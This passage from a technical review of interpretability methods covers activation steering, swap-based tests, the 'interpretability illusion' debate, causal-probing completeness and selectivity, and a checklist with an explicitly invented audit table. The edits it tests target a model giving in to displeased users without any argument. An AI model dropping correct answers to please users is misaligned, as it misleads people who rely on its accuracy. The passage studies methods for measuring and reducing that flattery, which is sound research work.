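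The MLP direction lost most of its effect when the part that doesn't influence the MLP's output was removed, while the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect in the equivalent test. An MLP has plenty of room for such illusions because many of its internal dimensions don't influence its output, including at least 2,304 of 3,072 in GPT-2 Small. The researchers even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, where most steering already takes place.

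### Replies to the illusion argument

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the test would also reject a genuine direction. In the small network, the genuine direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

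That result depends on leaving the vector short. Scaling it back to length 1, as the original test does, makes the output 5 again. But the illusory direction also gives 5 with rescaling, and without rescaling it gives 2.6, a better result than the genuine direction's. The objection therefore still holds in a different form, because neither version of the test distinguishes the two directions in this network.

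Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, since swapping the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions. Makelov and colleagues had argued that removing nearly half of the model's preference is a lot for one component, because several components usually contribute to a prediction. Wu and colleagues' criticism is more convincing for a separate experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts. A direction learned from one pair may not work for any other. Wu and colleagues want researchers to use many examples and test on new ones.

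The disagreement is partly about the word "illusion". The MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel, and a swap along one direction might separate them. Makelov and colleagues think this is less likely than a dormant pathway, but Wu and colleagues would consider a well-supported case an interesting discovery about the model.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, ask how much of an edit's effect the network produces by itself. They compare the effect of each learned direction with the effect of swapping the whole activation at the same place, which involves no learning. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of the activation add up to the effect of swapping the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the opposite way. Training a direction to have the largest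 possible effect favours such parts.

In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review. Swapping the whole activation at one word in layer 10 had 10% of the effect of changing the entire input, but editing along a learned direction at the same place had 86%. Holding the model's attention patterns fixed removed most of the learned direction's effect. In other tests, training directions to match the network's own effect, rather than to maximise the effect, removed most of the excess effect.

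This comparison measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction is genuine. The illusory direction in the small network passes, because swapping it has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole activation. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine fails, because swapping it has a larger effect than swapping the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested only swaps, so their figures do not apply to steering. Their theory suggests that, under some simplifying conditions, swaps along a difference of means should not have a larger effect than swapping the whole activation, which is mildly reassuring for the most common kind of edit.

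### Measuring completeness and selectivity

To check whether an edit changed the intended concept, a researcher needs a measurement that did not guide the edit. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* uses validation probes for this. The researchers trained the probes that guide edits on 40% of their sentences, trained the validation probes on another 40%, and tested on the rest. They balanced the validation data so that the target concept did not correlate with the other concept they measured, because a validation probe could otherwise have confused the two.

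Suppose the concept has two values, and let p be the probability the validation probe assigns to the intended value after the edit. If the edit should switch the concept, completeness is p. If the edit should remove the concept, the ideal p is 0.5, and completeness is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|. For selectivity, let q be the probability of another concept's more likely value before the edit, and q′ the probability of the same value afterwards. Selectivity is 1 − |q′ − q|/q.

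The researchers edited BERT's activations for sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The target concept was the number (singular or plural) of the subject ("boy"), and the other concept was the number of the noun nearer the blank ("keys"). The table shows results for the final layer.

| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep, a linear switch | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
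| FGSM, a nonlinear switch | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP, a linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE, a linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves activations across their boundaries instead of deleting the information they detect. The researchers think it scores better because an English subject can be singular or plural but always has a grammatical number. Removing number therefore produces activations that match no real sentence. The validation probe was not trained on anything like them, which may partly explain removal's low score.

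Nonlinear edits had the best combined scores in layers 1 to 9, but no method did well in every layer. Edits with higher scores generally changed BERT's choice of verb more. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same scores to a much larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that a more powerful edit may be more complete but may also cause more collateral damage. Such damage makes it hard to tell what changed the behaviour.

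### Activations outside the normal range

Edits can also produce activations that the model never produces on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric reason in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the normal activations for some concept fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in it, but combining the first entry of one with the second entry of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre.

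The team, separate from the one that tested preventative steering, found such departures from natural activations with three common methods: edits along a mean difference, reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, and swaps along learned directions. It detected them by comparing edited activations with natural ones, using the distance between natural activations as a baseline.

A departure is often harmless. If later layers ignore it, the output stays the same. But a departure can also activate a hidden pathway that produces the expected behaviour for the wrong reason, or change behaviour in situations the tests don't cover. Grant and colleagues reduced the departures in one 7-billion-parameter model by adding a penalty when they trained the swap, without making it less accurate.

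Keeping an edit small doesn't remove the risk. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a swap along one direction can activate a pathway the model was not using, even though the swap is never longer than the natural difference between the two activations.

### A checking procedure

Barez and colleagues propose a general framework for evaluating claims about a model's internals. For an edit against giving in to displeased users, a developer could combine the checks from the studies above as follows:

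1. Write matched texts. Each pair should have the same question, first answer and argument, and should differ only in whether the user sounds displeased. Compute the direction from some pairs and keep the others for testing. Record activations at the tokens where the edit will act, because matching the texts substantially changed the results of Sadeghi and Becker.
2. Compare the edit with at least 20 random directions that have an equal side effect on neutral text. Sadeghi and Becker warn that equal disturbance there need not mean equal disturbance on the task, so also check the quality of the replies. Repeat the control at every strength reported, which the triage study did not do for its best result.
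3. Remove the concept as well as adding it. Adding displeasure should make the model give in more to neutral users, and removing it should make the model give in less to displeased ones. To remove it, set the component along the direction to its average in neutral texts, since zero may match no real text. Apply the same operation to random directions, as amnesic probing did.
4. Swap activations between the two texts of a pair. First swap the whole activation at the edited place, then only the component along the direction. If only the direction has an effect, do not conclude that the model normally uses that place. Repeat the whole swap together with other positions, because some information takes effect only in combination.
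5. Train a second probe on other topics and wording, with displeasure unrelated to whether the user is right. Use it to measure completeness, and use further probes for other concepts to measure selectivity.
6. Plot the effect at several strengths in both directions. It should grow steadily until the text deteriorates. Read the replies at each strength, because a count of one behaviour would miss the kind of switch that Hewitt produced.
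7. Fix the direction, layer and strength, then test new topics, languages and role prompts. Run the unedited model under the same conditions.
8. Count corrections and disruptions separately. Include conversations in which the user is right, because a model that never changes its mind would otherwise get a perfect score.

Steps 2, 7 and 8 mainly test whether the behaviour changed as intended. Steps 3, 5 and 6 test whether the concept explains the change, and step 4 tests whether the model normally uses the representation. All of these steps depend on the matched texts.

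### An audit with invented numbers

Suppose a developer tests two edits on a model. The numbers in the table are invented. In 200 conversations, the model's first answer is right and the user is displeased but gives no argument, so the model should keep its answer. In another 200, the first answer is wrong and the user offers a sound correction.

Edit A subtracts a difference of means (displeased minus neutral) from the residual stream. Edit B pushes along a direction inside an MLP. The developer learned this direction by gradient descent, to maximize the effect of swapping it between paired texts. The last column shows the average for 20 random directions in the residual stream. The swap rows show the change in the log-odds of giving in, as a share of the change from making the user's message neutral.

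| Check (invented numbers) | Unedited | Edit A | Edit B | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave in without an argument, of 200 | 80 | 36 | 34 | 76 |
| Replies corrected, replies spoiled | – | 50, 6 | 54, 8 | 16, 12 |
| Accepted a sound correction, of 200 | 150 | 146 | 143 | 147 |
| Gave in on new topics and in new languages, of 100 | 41 | 20 | 21 | 39 |
| Gave in to neutral users after the opposite push, of 200 | 20 | 66 | 59 | 23 |
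| Gave in with the component set to its neutral average, of 200 | 80 | 41 | 43 | 78 |
| Gave in at half strength, at 1.5 times strength, of 200 | 80 | 57, 29 | 59, 30 | 78, 75 |
| Effect of swapping the whole activation | – | 0.70 | 0.02 | – |
| Effect of swapping only the direction | – | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Completeness, selectivity | – | 0.85, 0.90 | 0.10, 0.88 | 0.03, 0.95 |

Both edits pass the behavioural tests. Edit A corrects 44 more replies than it spoils and Edit B corrects 46 more, compared with 4 for random directions. Neither makes the model much less likely to accept a sound correction. Both work in new conditions, in both directions and over a range of strengths. These tests alone give a developer no reason to prefer Edit A.

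The swaps distinguish Edit A from Edit B. Where Edit A acts, swapping the whole activation produces 70% of the effect of changing the message, and swapping the direction alone produces 60%. Most of the influence of displeasure on the reply therefore passes through this place and along this direction. Where Edit B acts, swapping the whole activation has almost no effect. Since the effects of the parts roughly add up, the rest of the activation must contribute about −0.53, which cancels nearly all of the direction's 0.55. Edit B has either activated a dormant pathway or separated two signals that normally cancel.

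The second probe supports this reading. Before any edit, it assigns displeased users an average 0.95 probability of being displeased. Edit A lowers this to 0.15, a completeness of 0.85, while Edit B lowers it only to 0.90. The harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity is 0.87 for Edit A and 0.18 for Edit B. After Edit B, the model gives in less but still represents the user as displeased.

Edit B may still be useful. Makelov and colleagues accept that activating a dormant pathway is not a problem when the aim is only to change what a model does. The developer can say that Edit B makes the model maintain its position more often in the conditions tested, but not that it stops the model from treating displeasure as evidence. Edit B also needs wider testing before deployment, because nobody knows what else its pathway does.

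### What the checks cannot establish

Even Edit A's results do not prove that its direction represents displeasure. The displeased messages might all imply that the user is about to leave, and the model might respond to that instead. Matched texts rule out only the alternatives their writer thought of, and a second probe can learn the same wrong feature if that feature also accompanies displeasure in its training texts. The second probe is also less reliable on activations unlike those it was trained on, and an edit can produce such activations.

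Selectivity covers only the concepts someone chose to measure. An edit could leave politeness and topic unchanged but alter how the model handles medical risk. A larger test set is less likely to miss such a change but still can, especially if the change appears only with rare inputs.

A failed swap is also hard to interpret. Makelov and colleagues note that a model may have backup components that are normally inactive on a task but take over when an edit changes the main route. The reply would then stay the same even though the model normally uses the representation the developer changed.
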